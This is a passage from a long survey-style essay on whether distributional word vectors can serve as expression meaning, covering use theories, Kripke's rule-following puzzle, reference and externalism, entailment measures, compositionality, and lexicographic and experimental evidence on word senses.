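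The step from here to meaning relies on the philosophical view that concepts are abilities. Someone who has the concept CAT can recognise cats, tell them apart from other things and draw conclusions about them. By analogy, someone who has the concept THEWORDCAT can recognise the word and draw conclusions from its occurrence, especially about what a speaker may be using it for. The concept is therefore the starting point for interpreting the word, which is the role expression meaning was supposed to play.

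The argument shows at most that a hearer needs this concept. Hearers also need to tell the vowel in "cat" from the vowel in "cut", and nobody calls that ability the meaning of "cat". So being necessary for interpretation isn't enough to make something meaning, and the same point counts against including rhyme. If the meaning of "cat" included the fact that it rhymes with "hat", the word would have no exact translation in any language where its counterpart sounds different. Even if the vector leaves out most information about rhyme because written text contains little of it, that would be an accident of using text, since Westera and Boleda allow models that include audio, which could bring rhyme back in.

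Register is a harder case, because it does affect written text. Boleda lists the nearest neighbours of four words for men in one model. The neighbours of "man" include "woman", "gentleman" and "person". Those of "chap" are "bloke", "guy", "lad", "fella" and "man", and those of "guy" are "bloke", "chap", "doofus", "dude" and "fella". "Chap" and "guy" apply to the same people, but their distributions differ, so on the strong view their meanings differ too.

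A defender can accept this result. A hearer can conclude something from a speaker's choice of "chap" over "guy", so the difference between the words helps with interpretation. And synonyms don't need identical meanings. Grindrod and colleagues argue that two people can communicate if the meanings they attach to a word are similar enough, and a defender can apply the same standard to the meanings of two words. "Chap" and "guy" would then be nearly synonymous, which is how many linguists would describe them.

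But similarity between vectors mixes several things together. Grindrod gives an example from a small transformer model, using a technique that breaks the model's activity into features people can interpret. At the word "growing", near the start of *Moby-Dick*, four features stood out. One responded to forms of "grow" and another to the ending "-ing". The other two seemed to respond to first-person language and to verbs that go with parts of the body. Only the first comes close to the dictionary meaning. This was a contextual vector, computed for that one occurrence, but Grindrod thinks that fixed token embeddings also mix semantic properties with others, and that we have to disentangle them. If so, the meaning is only one component of the abstraction. This differs from the usual complaint by defenders of the weak view, that the abstraction contains too little to be the meaning.

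### Can a summary of uses explain them?

We ordinarily explain what people say partly by what their words mean. But a summary of what people say seems unable to explain it, much as a batting average can't explain a cricketer's runs.

Horwich built his 1998 theory around the demand that meaning should help to explain use. According to Katzav, the theory gives each word a "basic acceptance property", which determines when speakers accept that the word applies to something. For "red", this is roughly the disposition to apply the word to a surface one is looking at when, and only when, the surface is clearly red. All other uses of "red" stem from this disposition together with other factors, such as the properties of other words. The meaning of "red" is the property of having uses that stem from this disposition. For "bachelor", the basic regularity is that we accept the sentence "The bachelors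 are the unmarried men", according to a review of Horwich's later book *Reflections on Meaning* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

Horwich therefore starts from use, as Westera and Boleda do, but reaches a different view of meaning. He wants an expression's meaning to explain its uses, as the pull of the moon and the sun explains the tides. An abstraction over uses is more like a tide table based on past tides, which may predict tomorrow's tide very well but doesn't explain it.

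Fodor and Lepore objected that use theories make a word's meaning change whenever a discovery leads people to affirm a new sentence. Horwich replied that only a word's basic property determines its meaning, and a discovery about cats doesn't change the basic property of "cat". Someone who identifies meaning with an abstraction over all uses can't give this reply, because the abstraction includes every new use. They can say only that one more use among millions changes the meaning very little.

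One of the problems with Horwich's theory favours Westera and Boleda's view. Katzav points out that people use words in conjectures, jokes and flirtation, where they needn't accept what they say. A chemist who merely conjectures that a flask contains phlogiston, a substance people once thought was released by burning, doesn't accept that it does. So a disposition to accept sentences can't explain her use of the word, although the word's meaning surely bears on that use. Horwich leaves such uses unexplained because he treats one kind of use as basic, whereas an abstraction over all uses at least covers them.

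But Katzav also rejects the obvious remedy, that all the dispositions to use a word together make up its meaning, because something has to coordinate them so that a speaker doesn't both accept that there is phlogiston in the flask and merely conjecture it. He compares them to the parts of an army, which act as one because a single command directs them. On the common-sense view, the meaning coordinates the dispositions, which it can't do if it simply consists of them. A vector is a single object rather than a mere collection, but its unity comes from the arithmetic, and it doesn't coordinate anyone's speech.

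Katzav himself suggests that a use theorist could drop the demand that meaning explain use, since he thinks it premature to insist that a theory of meaning satisfy common sense. Harris was inclined in this direction. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021), a defence of language models, quotes his remark that linguists often discover a formal regularity when they don't settle for the explanation that something is "due to meaning". Yet Harris added that the thing being explained may still be due to meaning in one sense, and *The Singleton Fallacy* assumes that meanings affect the words people produce. If they do, we have good reason to expect evidence of meaning in a corpus, but this supports the correlation and not the identity.

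The other reply is that the meaning abstracts over earlier uses and helps to explain later ones. But past uses can affect a speaker only through what she retains from them. A summary of a whole community's uses explains nothing she does unless she has something like it in her head. She might instead have stored individual conversations, and then the abstraction would describe the uses that shaped her speech but would not guide it. Whether the strong view can meet Horwich's demand therefore depends partly on how memory works.

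### Mistakes

People also use words wrongly. Many call spiders "insects", and an abstraction over all uses includes these along with the correct ones. Even corrections can make the problem worse. If a program counts which words occur together but skips common ones such as "are" and "not", "Spiders are not insects" raises the same count as "Spiders are insects". A more sophisticated model can distinguish the two sentences, but it still has to determine which to follow.

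The philosophical version of this objection comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein, where he argues against theories that explain meaning by speakers' dispositions. Guardo, in *Two Epistemological Arguments against Two Semantic Dispositionalisms*, lists Kripke's three arguments: speakers are disposed to make mistakes, their dispositions don't cover every possible occasion of use, and describing what speakers will do doesn't explain what they should do. All three also apply to a summary of what speakers have done.

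A well-known puzzle illustrates the second argument. Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes an operation, "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition for numbers below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit both operations, so nothing in them shows that she should answer 125 rather than 5 when asked for 68 + 57. An abstraction over her past uses of "plus" would be the same whichever operation she had meant, so it can't determine which one she meant.

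One could reply that methods of abstraction favour simple patterns, and addition is simpler, but Kripke considered an appeal to simplicity and rejected it. A preference for simple patterns can also override the facts. After compression, the toy table of animals showed "cat" near "bark" far more often than the two words really occurred together. But the puzzle isn't a reason to prefer a rival theory. Kripke raised it against mental images and intentions too, so a Gricean who explains word meaning by what speakers intend also faces it.

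The third argument is more controversial. Kripke wrote that the relation between meaning and future action is "normative, not descriptive". Many philosophers took him to mean that if "green" means green, speakers are obliged to apply it only to green things. Such an obligation would refute any purely descriptive theory, since no summary of what people did implies an obligation. Others deny that this obligation exists. They accept that "green" applies correctly only to green things, but they think this merely sorts applications into true and false ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke said in a 2021 seminar that he meant only hypothetical prescriptions, which tell speakers what to do given some aim, such as speaking the truth. Westera and Boleda can accept prescriptions of this kind.

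Even if meaning imposes no obligations, it still sorts uses into correct and incorrect, and an abstraction over uses doesn't provide that sorting. It shows that "insect" often occurs near "beetle" and fairly often near "spider". These frequencies differ only in degree, and no degree marks the point at which calling something an insect becomes false. A defender of the identity could appeal to the community. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes an approach that Kripke found in Wittgenstein, on which we judge that someone means green by "green" if her use agrees with ours. This suggests that a mistake is a use that departs from the general pattern. The idea works well for slips of the tongue and for people who say "infer" when they mean "imply", but less well when most people share the mistake. If most people called spiders "insects", it would count biologists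 as mistaken for disagreeing.

A better reply, which fits Westera and Boleda's view, is that these mistakes concern truth, and truth belongs to what speakers mean on particular occasions. At a picnic, someone who finds a spider in her lemonade can say "There's an insect in my drink", and nobody misunderstands her. In a biology exam, the same use of "insect" would be marked wrong. On this view, the standing meaning of "insect" only gives hearers a starting point, and whether it is correct to call a spider an insect depends on the occasion. Many philosophers will find this hard to accept, because they think "Spiders are insects" is false whoever says it, and false partly because of what "insect" means.

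## Reference, truth and composition: accounts on which the abstraction is only part of meaning

In 1997 the philosopher Diego Marconi distinguished two sides of knowing a word. Inferential competence is knowing how the word connects with other words, for instance that cats are animals, or that to arrive somewhere one has to move. Referential competence is knowing how to find the right word for an object and the right object for a word. Lenci illustrates the difference with the example of someone who has read many pages about aardvarks but may still fail to recognise one at the zoo. Vectors computed from text can account for the inferential side at most. If both sides belong to a word's meaning, an abstraction over textual contexts is only part of it.

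People who accept this disagree about what the missing part is. Psychologists have mostly proposed perception, while linguists and logicians have proposed truth.

### Adding perception

On the "embodied" view of the mind, concepts consist of traces of perceiving and acting. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed in 1999 that someone who knows the meaning of "aardvark" can mentally simulate her experiences with aardvarks. Glenberg and Mehta went further in 2008 and denied that patterns among words play any part in forming meaning, which would rule out even the weak view. In the same year, Barsalou and colleagues suggested as a compromise that people use word patterns for superficial processing and simulations for deeper understanding.

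Lenci doubts that the evidence justifies giving word patterns so small a role. Studies that link words to perception and movement also fit Mahon and Caramazza's view that concepts are abstract and that activity merely spreads from them to the systems for perceiving and moving. The embodied view also suits some words better than others. People probably need some experience of dogs to learn "dog", but they learn "society" mostly from how others talk. Lenci therefore proposes that language may contribute more to abstract words than to concrete ones. It may also contribute more to some aspects of a single word's meaning, such as the fact that a lion is an animal, and to some mental processes more than others. He leaves it to experiments to determine how much language contributes in each case.

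A defender of the strong view could try to account for perception by adding pictures to the contexts. According to Emerson's *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?*, joining a list of image features to a finished text vector leaves the text part as detached from the world as before, so it is better to train a single model on both from the start. But Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that even a model with image input may represent only patterns among pixels. In their view, a system's internal states connect to the world through a learning history that selected those states because they carry information that guides successful behaviour, and images and a robot body are neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

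It is also doubtful that every competent speaker needs referential competence. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) retells an example from Hilary Putnam. Many English speakers cannot tell an elm from a beech and know nothing that distinguishes them. Yet if such a speaker points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she has said something false, because her word applies to beeches even though she couldn't pick one out. So the aardvark example shows that readers can lack a skill, but not that they lack the word's meaning. The elm example suggests that a word can be true of some things and false of others whatever the speaker can recognise, and this is the part of meaning that logicians want to add.

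### An inference that runs one way

"John drives a car" entails "John drives a vehicle", because whenever the first is true, the second is too. The reverse fails, since John might drive a van. But the cosine of "car" and "vehicle" is the same in both directions, because multiplying two rows of numbers gives the same result in either order, so we can't use it to tell which sentence entails the other. The cosine also doesn't distinguish between relations that support different inferences. "Buy" and "acquire" are close, and either can replace the other without changing whether the sentence is true, at least in Lenci's example of Google and a company. "Car" and "van" are also close, but replacing one with the other can make a true sentence false.

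The cosine is symmetric, but some other measures for comparing vectors are asymmetric. Some researchers have assumed that a general word should occur in all the contexts of a more specific one, so "vehicle" should occur wherever "car" does. Emerson mentions a counterexample by Laura Rimell, in which "mane" is a likely neighbour of "lion" but not of "animal", although every lion is an animal. People choose a level of detail that suits the conversation, and someone discussing manes will usually say which animal has one. Patterns of use therefore reflect what is worth saying as well as what is true.

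Entailment may still be detectable in these patterns. An earlier theory by William Merrill and colleagues assumed that people always avoid redundancy. Someone who has just said that John drives a car would then have no reason to add that he drives a vehicle, and an ideal model of which sentences occur together would reflect this. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied a test of this kind to real language models. The test detected entailment well above chance across many datasets, but in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction, apparently because people repeat themselves more than the theory allowed. The result supports a correlation between entailment and distribution. It also shows how hard it is to infer entailment from distribution alone, since the researchers had to know already which sentences entail which to discover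 that the direction was reversed.

Emerson's remedy is to represent a word as a region in a space of possible things, rather than as a point. The region for "car" can then lie wholly inside the region for "vehicle", so that being a car implies being a vehicle but not the reverse. A similar option is to represent a word as a classifier, a function that takes a thing and returns how likely the word is to be true of it. This allows for borderline cases, such as a vessel that is rather wide for a cup and rather narrow for a bowl. Representing each word as a probability distribution over the space would not work. "Animal" covers more of the space than "dog", so its probability is spread more thinly and is lower around any particular dog. "Animal" would therefore look like a poor description of that dog, even though it is true.

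Emerson thinks that to understand a language is to know how to evaluate whether its sentences are true in a given situation. He agrees with the strong view that standing meaning has to be an abstraction across uses, since every use has some context, but he disputes the form of the abstraction. Westera and Boleda expect it to be a vector, which is neither true nor false of anything, while Emerson wants a function that sorts things into those a word is true of and those it isn't. Such a function is much harder to learn from text, because text contains the word "dog" but not the dogs it describes. The program has to infer what the sentences describe, which takes a lot of computation.

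### Putting truth into the contexts

In *Lexicalised compositionality*, Copestake and Herbelot work out what contexts would have to be like for truth to follow from them. They imagine a tiny world in which a black sphere jiggles and a white cube rotates. Its speakers have the word "a", the nouns "sphere", "cube" and "object", and a few adjectives and verbs. Not counting repetitive sentences such as "a white white cube rotates", eight sentences are true there, including "a cube rotates", "a white cube rotates", "an object rotates" and "an object jiggles".

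A word's "ideal distribution" is the set of contexts it has in all the true sentences, each labelled with the situation its sentence describes. "Cube" has two contexts, "a … rotates" and "a white … rotates". "Object" has both of these and two more, from the sentences about the sphere. The contexts of "cube" are a subset of those of "object", as they should be if every cube is an object. If we also know which thing each sentence is about, we can collect those things for the sentences with "cube" and get exactly the set of cubes. Formal semanticists call this set the word's extension, and many build their theories on it.

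So distribution can yield reference and entailment only if truth already determines which sentences are included. A real corpus contains lies, novels and mistakes, and omits much that is too obvious to mention. Copestake and Herbelot say that real data won't show the subset relation between "cube" and "object", and they accept that real understanding requires some connection to perceived situations. They treat the ideal distribution as the sentences a speaker could produce about a situation, given her vocabulary and beliefs. This is a reasonable description of knowing a language, but it doesn't summarize how people have used a word, because it includes countless sentences that nobody has said. It also leaves out the difference between "policeman" and "cop", which the strong view counts as part of meaning, because the two words have the same ideal distribution and differ only in actual use.

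Venhuizen, Hendriks and colleagues, in *Distributional Formal Semantics*, keep the vectors but change what they record. Their columns are whole states of affairs, and a sentence gets a 1 for every state in which it is true and a 0 for every other. Suppose there are 100 states, that John drives a vehicle in 40 of them, and that in 30 of those 40 the vehicle is a car. The cosine of the two sentences is 30 divided by the square root of 30 × 40, or about 0.87, in both directions. But the same vectors also yield probabilities, and from these one can compute how strongly a sentence $b$ supports a sentence $a$. If $b$ makes $a$ more likely, the score is

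$$\text{inference}(a,b)=\frac{P(a\mid b)-P(a)}{1-P(a)}$$

Given that John drives a car, he certainly drives a vehicle, so the score is (1 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 1, the maximum, which it reaches only when $b$ entails $a$. Given that he drives a vehicle, the probability that it is a car is 0.75, so the score is (0.75 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.64. This shows that vectors can represent entailment. Whether they do depends on whether they record which words occur together or the conditions under which sentences are true. Venhuizen and colleagues record truth conditions, using 150 sampled states and 51 basic propositions in their demonstration, so their vectors summarise a world rather than the uses of an expression.

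Another way to combine the two traditions is to put word vectors inside a logical formula. Formal semanticists commonly analyse one reading of "Every man loves a woman" as

$$\forall x\,(\text{man}(x)\rightarrow\exists y\,(\text{woman}(y)\wedge\text{love}(x,y)))$$

which says that for every man there is some woman he loves. Muskens and Sadrzadeh, in *Lambdas, Vectors, and Word Meaning in Context*, keep this structure and give each content word an extra slot for a vector that selects one of its senses. Water runs, animals run and people run out of time. The vector for the subject has to lie close enough to the kind of subject that a given sense of "run" prefers. "Every", "a", "and" and "or" keep their usual logical definitions.

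Here Muskens and Sadrzadeh use the vectors to help choose a sense, and in the logic they simply assume that each sense comes with a set of things it is true of. They also assume that each word has a finite number of senses, which Westera and Boleda deny. Westera and Boleda take the vector for "cat" to model a concept of the word, so they think it does not belong in a formula that should be about cats.

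### "Words don't refer, speakers do"

Westera and Boleda accept that vectors handle reference, truth and entailment badly, but they exclude all three from expression meaning. Their slogan, that words don't refer but speakers do, comes from the philosopher P. F. Strawson's 1950 work. The phrase "the prime minister" picked out one person in 1985 and another in 2005. Its meaning hadn't changed, so it seems natural to say that the speakers did the referring and used the phrase to do it.

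Truth and entailment then also belong to speaker meaning, as reference does. We can't say whether "The red cat is chasing a mouse" is true until we know which cat and what kind of mouse the speaker means. Entailment is defined by truth, so it also depends on what the speaker means. Suppose John is four years old and has a pedal car, and his mother says "John drives a car". Whether it follows that he drives a vehicle depends on what she wants to convey by "car" and what we mean by "vehicle". On this view, the symmetry of cosine similarity is not a defect in word vectors, because entailment is not a relation between words.

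Westera and Boleda also explain why sharp notions such as truth work for speaker meaning but not for expression meaning. A theory of speaker meaning has to describe only one speaker in one situation, who may well have a particular cat in mind. A theory of expression meaning has to cover countless conversations across a community, and they think no definition captures what these have in common. People often feel that a sentence such as "Jack and Jill got married" has truth conditions even out of context, and Westera and Boleda attribute this to our imagining a typical speaker. They argue that we care about what people are telling us, and notice expression meaning as little as we notice how we string speech sounds together.

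They point to software that starts with word vectors and ends with reference. Given a photograph and a description, a program looks up the vectors for the words, combines them with information from the image, and finds the object described. But it does this with a network trained to connect words with images, and much of what the system has learned about what cats look like, for example, may be stored in that network. The software therefore shows that vectors can be a starting point, but not that they contain all the word-specific information that interpretation requires.

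The strong view succeeds partly by redefining what a theory of meaning has to explain. The philosopher David Lewis wrote that "semantics with no treatment of truth-conditions is not semantics", and someone who uses "meaning" as Lewis did can agree with much of what Westera and Boleda say about vectors but call it a theory of something else. Still, the variety of uses gives Westera and Boleda an argument for limiting "meaning" as they do.

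This argument works well against a theory that gives "red" a fixed set of red things, but less well against Emerson's classifiers, which can be graded and can adjust to context. A word's standing meaning can contain information about what the word is true of without settling what it is true of on each occasion. Westera and Boleda themselves say that the vector for "cat" reflects past references to cats and so constrains future ones.

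A fairer test is whether the abstraction can do the job they describe. If it is a sufficient starting point, a hearer should be able to work out what the speaker means from the abstraction, the situation and general knowledge, without any further information about that particular expression. Whole sentences, names and logical words each test this in a different way.

### New sentences

People understand sentences they have never heard or read. Formal semanticists conclude that the meaning of a sentence must be composed from the meanings of its words and the way they are combined. This argument from productivity is awkward for the strong view, because a sentence that nobody has used has no uses to abstract over. A defender of the strong view has to either build the meanings of new sentences from their parts or deny that such sentences need an expression meaning of their own.

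Westera and Boleda say the productivity argument shows that people can work out what a speaker would mean by a new sentence, but doesn't settle where composition takes place. Someone who hears "The red cat is chasing a mouse" might combine all the word vectors into a sentence vector and then work out what the speaker means. She might instead work out what the speaker means by each word and combine the results. Or she could combine the vectors for "red" and "cat", identify the cat, and then combine it with the mouse and the chasing. Westera and Boleda favour dividing composition between the vectors and what the speaker means, as in this last case.

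The performance of vector models fits this compromise. They capture well how content words affect each other's meaning, such as the shift of "red" towards orange when it describes a cat's fur, but they are worse at structure. The simplest method, which Landauer and Dumais used in 1997, adds the word vectors, and Lenci notes that this makes "The dog bit the man" equivalent to "The man bit the dog". More elaborate methods can distinguish the two sentences. Yet according to Emerson, the best method in a well-known comparison multiplied the vectors number by number, which also ignores word order, and later work found that such methods do worse as sentences get longer.

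Emerson also argues that a sentence vector of fixed length must lose detail once sentences are long enough. We can extend "The dog chased the cat" with "which caught the mouse", and so on, and the number of possible meanings grows exponentially with the length of the sentence. A vector with a fixed number of dimensions and limited magnitude and precision can represent only a limited number of distinct meanings.

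So it makes sense to move most of composition out of the vectors, but perhaps not all of it can move to speaker meaning. In "The dog bit the man", English word order consistently determines who bit whom, and this hardly depends on the speaker's purposes. A defender of the strong view could treat the pattern "X bit Y" as an expression with its own uses, and hold that an abstraction over them includes the fact that the biter comes first. But the contexts would then have to include who was biting whom, and the hearer would still need a way to apply the pattern to a new dog and a new man.

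### Names and kinds

The idea that a word's history gives it a reference comes mainly from Saul Kripke and Putnam. Philosophers call it externalism, because it makes reference depend on facts outside the speaker's mind. Mandelkern and Linzen explain it with an invented student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." In fact, Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though the only substantial thing he believes about "Peano" fits Gödel. His word refers to Peano because a chain of earlier uses connects it to him. If ants happened to trace the same letters in the sand, the letters would not refer to anyone, because they would have no such chain behind them.

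Putnam's "Twin Earth" thought experiment raises a more direct problem for vectors. Twin Earth is just like our planet, except that the liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ, which looks and tastes like H₂O. Even before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, "water" refers to H₂O here and to XYZ there. Yet the two populations could have written exactly the same texts. A program would then compute identical vectors for the two words, and adding photographs wouldn't help, because the liquids look alike. If what "water" refers to is part of its standing meaning, an abstraction over texts and photographs can't be the whole of that meaning, however large the corpus.

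Westera and Boleda would have to say that speakers on the two planets use words with the same expression meaning to refer to different liquids. This isn't absurd, because you and I refer to different people with the word "I", and it means the same for both of us. The role Westera and Boleda give expression meaning also helps their case, since people in 1700 could understand a request for a glass of water without knowing its chemistry.

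Mandelkern and Linzen use these ideas to ask whether the words that language models produce can refer. They separate this from whether the model itself refers, following Kripke, who argued that what a speaker refers to can differ from what her word refers to. If a word's history were enough, words could refer without a speaker, and Westera and Boleda's slogan would be wrong. Mandelkern and Linzen claim only that history may be enough, and leave open whether someone who uses a name must also intend, at least implicitly, to use it as the community does.

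Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, answers that Kripke did require an intention. In Kripke's account, whoever picks up a name must "intend when he learns it to use it with the same reference" as the person he heard it from. Each link in the chain from Luke to Peano is therefore a speaker's intention, which makes externalism about names much easier to reconcile with Strawson's slogan.

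Ostertag also argues that a word's history, without intentions, can't single out exactly what the word refers to. Whenever people dealt with water, they also dealt with the oxygen in it, so the history of "water" doesn't explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Appealing to experts doesn't settle the matter, because what chemists mean by "water" varies too. A chemist who wants more warm water for a bath that keeps a reaction at the right temperature will accept ordinary water, but in an experiment sensitive to isotopes she will mean something more exact.

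Westera and Boleda would expect that variation. But the example also suggests a role for distribution that fits the weak view better. People ask for water when they want to drink or wash, and they don't use the word for what comes out of an oxygen cylinder. This pattern of use presumably helps to explain why "water" refers to the liquid rather than to one of its elements, while history explains why it refers to our liquid rather than to the one on Twin Earth. If so, reference depends both on the pattern of use and on history, which the pattern leaves out.

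Baggio and Murphy (2024) object to externalism more broadly in *On the referential capacity of language models*. They argue that names like "Peano" and words for natural kinds like "water" are a narrow class, and that it is hard to see what object or stuff the history of "democracy" could lead back to. "Here" and "now" require a speaker at a particular place and time. They repeat Strawson's point that people, rather than words, refer to things, and add that "lion" by itself refers to nothing, though a speaker can use "that lion" to refer to an animal.

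They do not support the strong view, however. They hold that a word is something like an instruction to the mind's systems for thinking and planning, and that language models lack the mental structures that would give most words their meaning. One can therefore accept everything Westera and Boleda say about reference and still deny that standing meaning is an abstraction over uses. Strawson's slogan removes an objection to that claim but does not support it.

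The elm and the beech are harder to fit into a scheme with only two levels. Putnam's explanation was that ordinary speakers defer to experts, so that "beech" in anyone's mouth applies to the trees that experts call beeches. Gregoromichelaki, Howes and colleagues, in *Normativity, Meaning Plasticity, and the Significance of Vector Space Semantics*, generalise this kind of thought in defence of vector models. They hold that reference and judgements about truth exist only at the level of groups and their history, and play no basic role in how individuals produce and understand speech. (They also think of the vectors as records of remembered episodes, which is closer to an exemplar model than to a summary.)

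This would explain why a hearer can manage without knowing what distinguishes the two trees. Yet a lasting fact about how a community uses "beech" isn't an intention that one speaker has on one occasion, so it isn't speaker meaning as Westera and Boleda define it. They could say that it isn't meaning at all, because hearers don't need it as a starting point. That reply works for someone who hears that a beech fell in the storm, but someone who has to cut down the beech and spare the elm needs to know more, or at least whom to ask.

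### "Not", "every" and "if"

Logical words are the most likely exceptions to the strong view, and people who combine vectors with logic usually treat them as exceptions. Copestake and Herbelot give nouns, verbs and adjectives a distributional meaning but define words like "a" in another way, as Muskens and Sadrzadeh do for "every" and "and". Edward Grefenstette studied a framework that represents all words with vectors and similar arrays of numbers, and found that its permitted operations could not express quantifiers such as "every". A later version could express them, but only by adding a dimension for every possible set of things.

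The distribution of these words does contain clues to their logic. "No dog ever barked" is normal English and "Some dog ever barked" isn't, because "ever" normally occurs in negative sentences and a few related kinds. But a learner who had noticed only this pattern would know where "no" can occur without knowing that "No dog barked" rules out a barking dog.

The defence that worked for "red", pointing out how much its uses vary, also works for some logical words. "If you're thirsty, there's beer in the fridge" doesn't mean that the beer is there only if someone is thirsty. "I'm not tired, I'm exhausted" doesn't deny that the speaker is tired in the ordinary sense. Logicians' definitions of "if" are notoriously poor descriptions of how people use it, so an abstraction over its uses may well be a better starting point than those definitions.

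"Every" is a harder case. A caretaker who says "Everyone has left" means everyone in the building, and the hearer has to work that out from the situation. But once the group is clear, the word always contributes the same thing, that the group contains no exceptions. Even someone who exaggerates with "Everyone knows that" relies on the hearer to start from "no exceptions" and then relax it. So "every" seems to have the kind of definable core that Westera and Boleda think no expression has. If a vector for "every" is enough for interpretation, it is because the hearer can get "no exceptions" from it, and she needs to know this about "every" in particular. They allow a formal theory of speaker meaning to account for this, but speaker meaning was supposed to be what changes from one occasion to the next, and the contribution of "every" stays the same.

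## Evidence from dictionary-making and from experiments on words with several senses

A dictionary lists a word's senses by number, and speakers might carry a similar list in their heads, a view linguists call sense enumeration. If this view is right, a hearer interprets a word by choosing one of its senses and needs no abstraction over all its uses. Westera and Boleda reject the view in a single sentence, citing lexicographers and computational linguists who found that uses are hard to sort into definable senses. That research and experiments on how people process words with several senses also bear on whether a word needs one abstraction or several.

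### How dictionaries arrive at their senses

In the early 1980s the COBUILD dictionary project began to use very large computerised corpora, which let lexicographers see hundreds of real uses of a word at once. Kilgarriff (1997), in *I don't believe in word senses*, describes how they turn these uses into a dictionary entry. The lexicographer calls up the corpus lines that contain the word and sorts them into clusters, so that the lines in each cluster have much in common with each other and little with the rest. Then she works out what the members of each cluster share, moving lines around as necessary, and writes the result up as a definition. She may not know what criteria she is sorting by, so Kilgarriff regards working out what the members share as a fallible attempt to make those criteria explicit afterwards.

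A dictionary sense is therefore an abstraction over a cluster of uses, and another lexicographer might reasonably cluster them differently. Kilgarriff compared four dictionaries for learners of English and found that their editors disagreed about whether the beans people plant and the beans they cook are beans in the same sense, and whether a cottage and a host can be charming in the same sense. Editors still have to divide a word's uses into senses, partly because people buy dictionaries to settle arguments. Kilgarriff concludes that senses exist only relative to a purpose. A translator, for instance, needs to distinguish the senses that the other language expresses with different words.

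Linguists have devised tests to settle such cases without a dictionary. "Mary arrived with a pike and so did Agnes" can mean that both women brought a fish or that both brought a medieval weapon, but not that they brought one of each, so "pike" is ambiguous. "Tom raised his hand and so did Dick" is fine if one raised his left hand and the other his right, so "hand" is merely general. It is less clear whether "Ellen bought some beans and so did Harry" can mean that she bought plants and he bought food. Kilgarriff found little evidence that the test helps where intuitions are unclear, which is where linguists need it. It can also mislead. "The newspaper costs 25p and sacked all its staff" sounds odd, but if we took that as proof that the copy and the company are separate senses, we would have to list a separate sense for every kind of thing that "newspaper" can stand for.

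Even a simple word has uses that its definition doesn't cover. Kilgarriff looked at all 715 examples of "handbag" and its forms in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British writing and speech. About 97% fitted the ordinary definition. The others included Margaret Thatcher hitting institutions with hers, a genre of dance music, and a football manager's description of a scuffle between players as "handbags at ten paces". "Briefcases at ten paces" would not convey the same thing, although a briefcase would work just as well as a weapon. The association with comic violence therefore belongs to the word as well as to the object. Westera and Boleda include this sort of knowledge in the concept of a word.

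But the 97% is also evidence against them. One definition covers most uses of "handbag", and Kilgarriff thinks people understand the others by combining the ordinary meaning with what they know about the world and about other phrases, such as "pistols at ten paces". If so, a hearer's starting point could leave out many rare uses, and she could still work them out when she met them.

Patrick Hanks, who had written and edited dictionary definitions for over thirty years, drew 1,000 random uses of the noun "bank" from a corpus for *Do Word Meanings Exist?* (2000). He found none in which the riverside and financial meanings were equally plausible. So people can sort uses of homonyms very well, and Hanks treats the two as different words that happen to share a spelling. Uses of a single word are harder to sort. A blood bank stores something for safekeeping but handles no money, and "a canoe nudged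 a bank of reeds" involves no sloping land. A lexicographer can add a sense for each of these, but the longer list hides how much the senses overlap and still misses many uses.

Hanks replaces the list of senses with components. "Bank", in its riverside sense, has the components "is land", "is sloping", "is long", "is elevated" and "situated beside water". None is necessary, since there are banks of snow and grassy banks beside roads. Each use activates at least one component and usually several. Together the components form the word's "meaning potential", and a lexicographer can calculate a default interpretation by counting how often each is active in a corpus. Components that normally compete can also be active together. Checking figures means inspecting them, and checking an army's advance means stopping it, but a committee with "very little checking power" has little power either to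 inspect things or to stop them.

A meaning potential is much like expression meaning as Westera and Boleda describe it, and Hanks likewise thinks that meanings proper are events that occur when people use words. But he denies that meaning can be read directly off a corpus, because a corpus contains only traces of what people meant. Somebody has to read and understand the sentences to count how often they describe sloping banks. Hanks therefore abstracts over interpreted uses, whereas a word vector abstracts over neighbouring words.

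### Letting people rate every sense

If the senses in a dictionary had sharp boundaries, people should agree about which sense a word has in a given sentence. With WordNet, an electronic dictionary widely used in computational linguistics, they agree only 67% to 78% of the time. The OntoNotes project merged similar senses until annotators agreed in about 90% of cases, but for some words, such as "leave", it couldn't reach that figure even after redrawing the boundaries several times.

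Annotators in these projects must choose one sense, so their disagreements could come from carelessness as well as from uses that fit several senses. In *Measuring Word Meaning in Context*, Erk, McCarthy and Gaylord (2013) instead asked people without special training to rate how well each WordNet sense of a word applied to a given sentence, from 1 ("completely different") through 3 ("similar") to 5 ("identical"). In the first round, three people rated 430 sentences containing 11 different words. In the second, eight people rated 260 sentences, ten for each of 26 words. The second group also did the traditional task of choosing one best sense, half of them before the ratings and half after, in case one task influenced the other.

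People frequently gave high ratings to more than one sense. One sentence described images that "tried to make messy reality neater than it really is". WordNet has six senses of "neat", and seven of the eight raters gave at least two of them a 3 or more. One rater gave all six at least a 3. For a sentence about a scientific "paper" in preparation, all three raters gave the top score to "scholarly article" and at least a 3 to "essay", and one of them also gave high scores to the senses for the material and the physical object. But some uses were clearer. For "dismiss our actions as irrelevant", all eight raters gave one sense a 5, and five of them gave every other sense a 1 or a 2.

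A rating of 3 means only "similar", so some of these ratings may show that two senses are alike rather than that a use belongs to both. Someone with two sharply separate senses in mind could still notice that a scholarly article is rather like an essay. If that explained the ratings, merging the similar senses should have solved the problem, but Erk and colleagues report that it didn't. Many of the ratings were inconsistent with any division into separate senses. The raters weren't answering at random, since the correlation between two raters averaged about 0.50 in the first round and ranged from 0.52 to 0.72 in the second.

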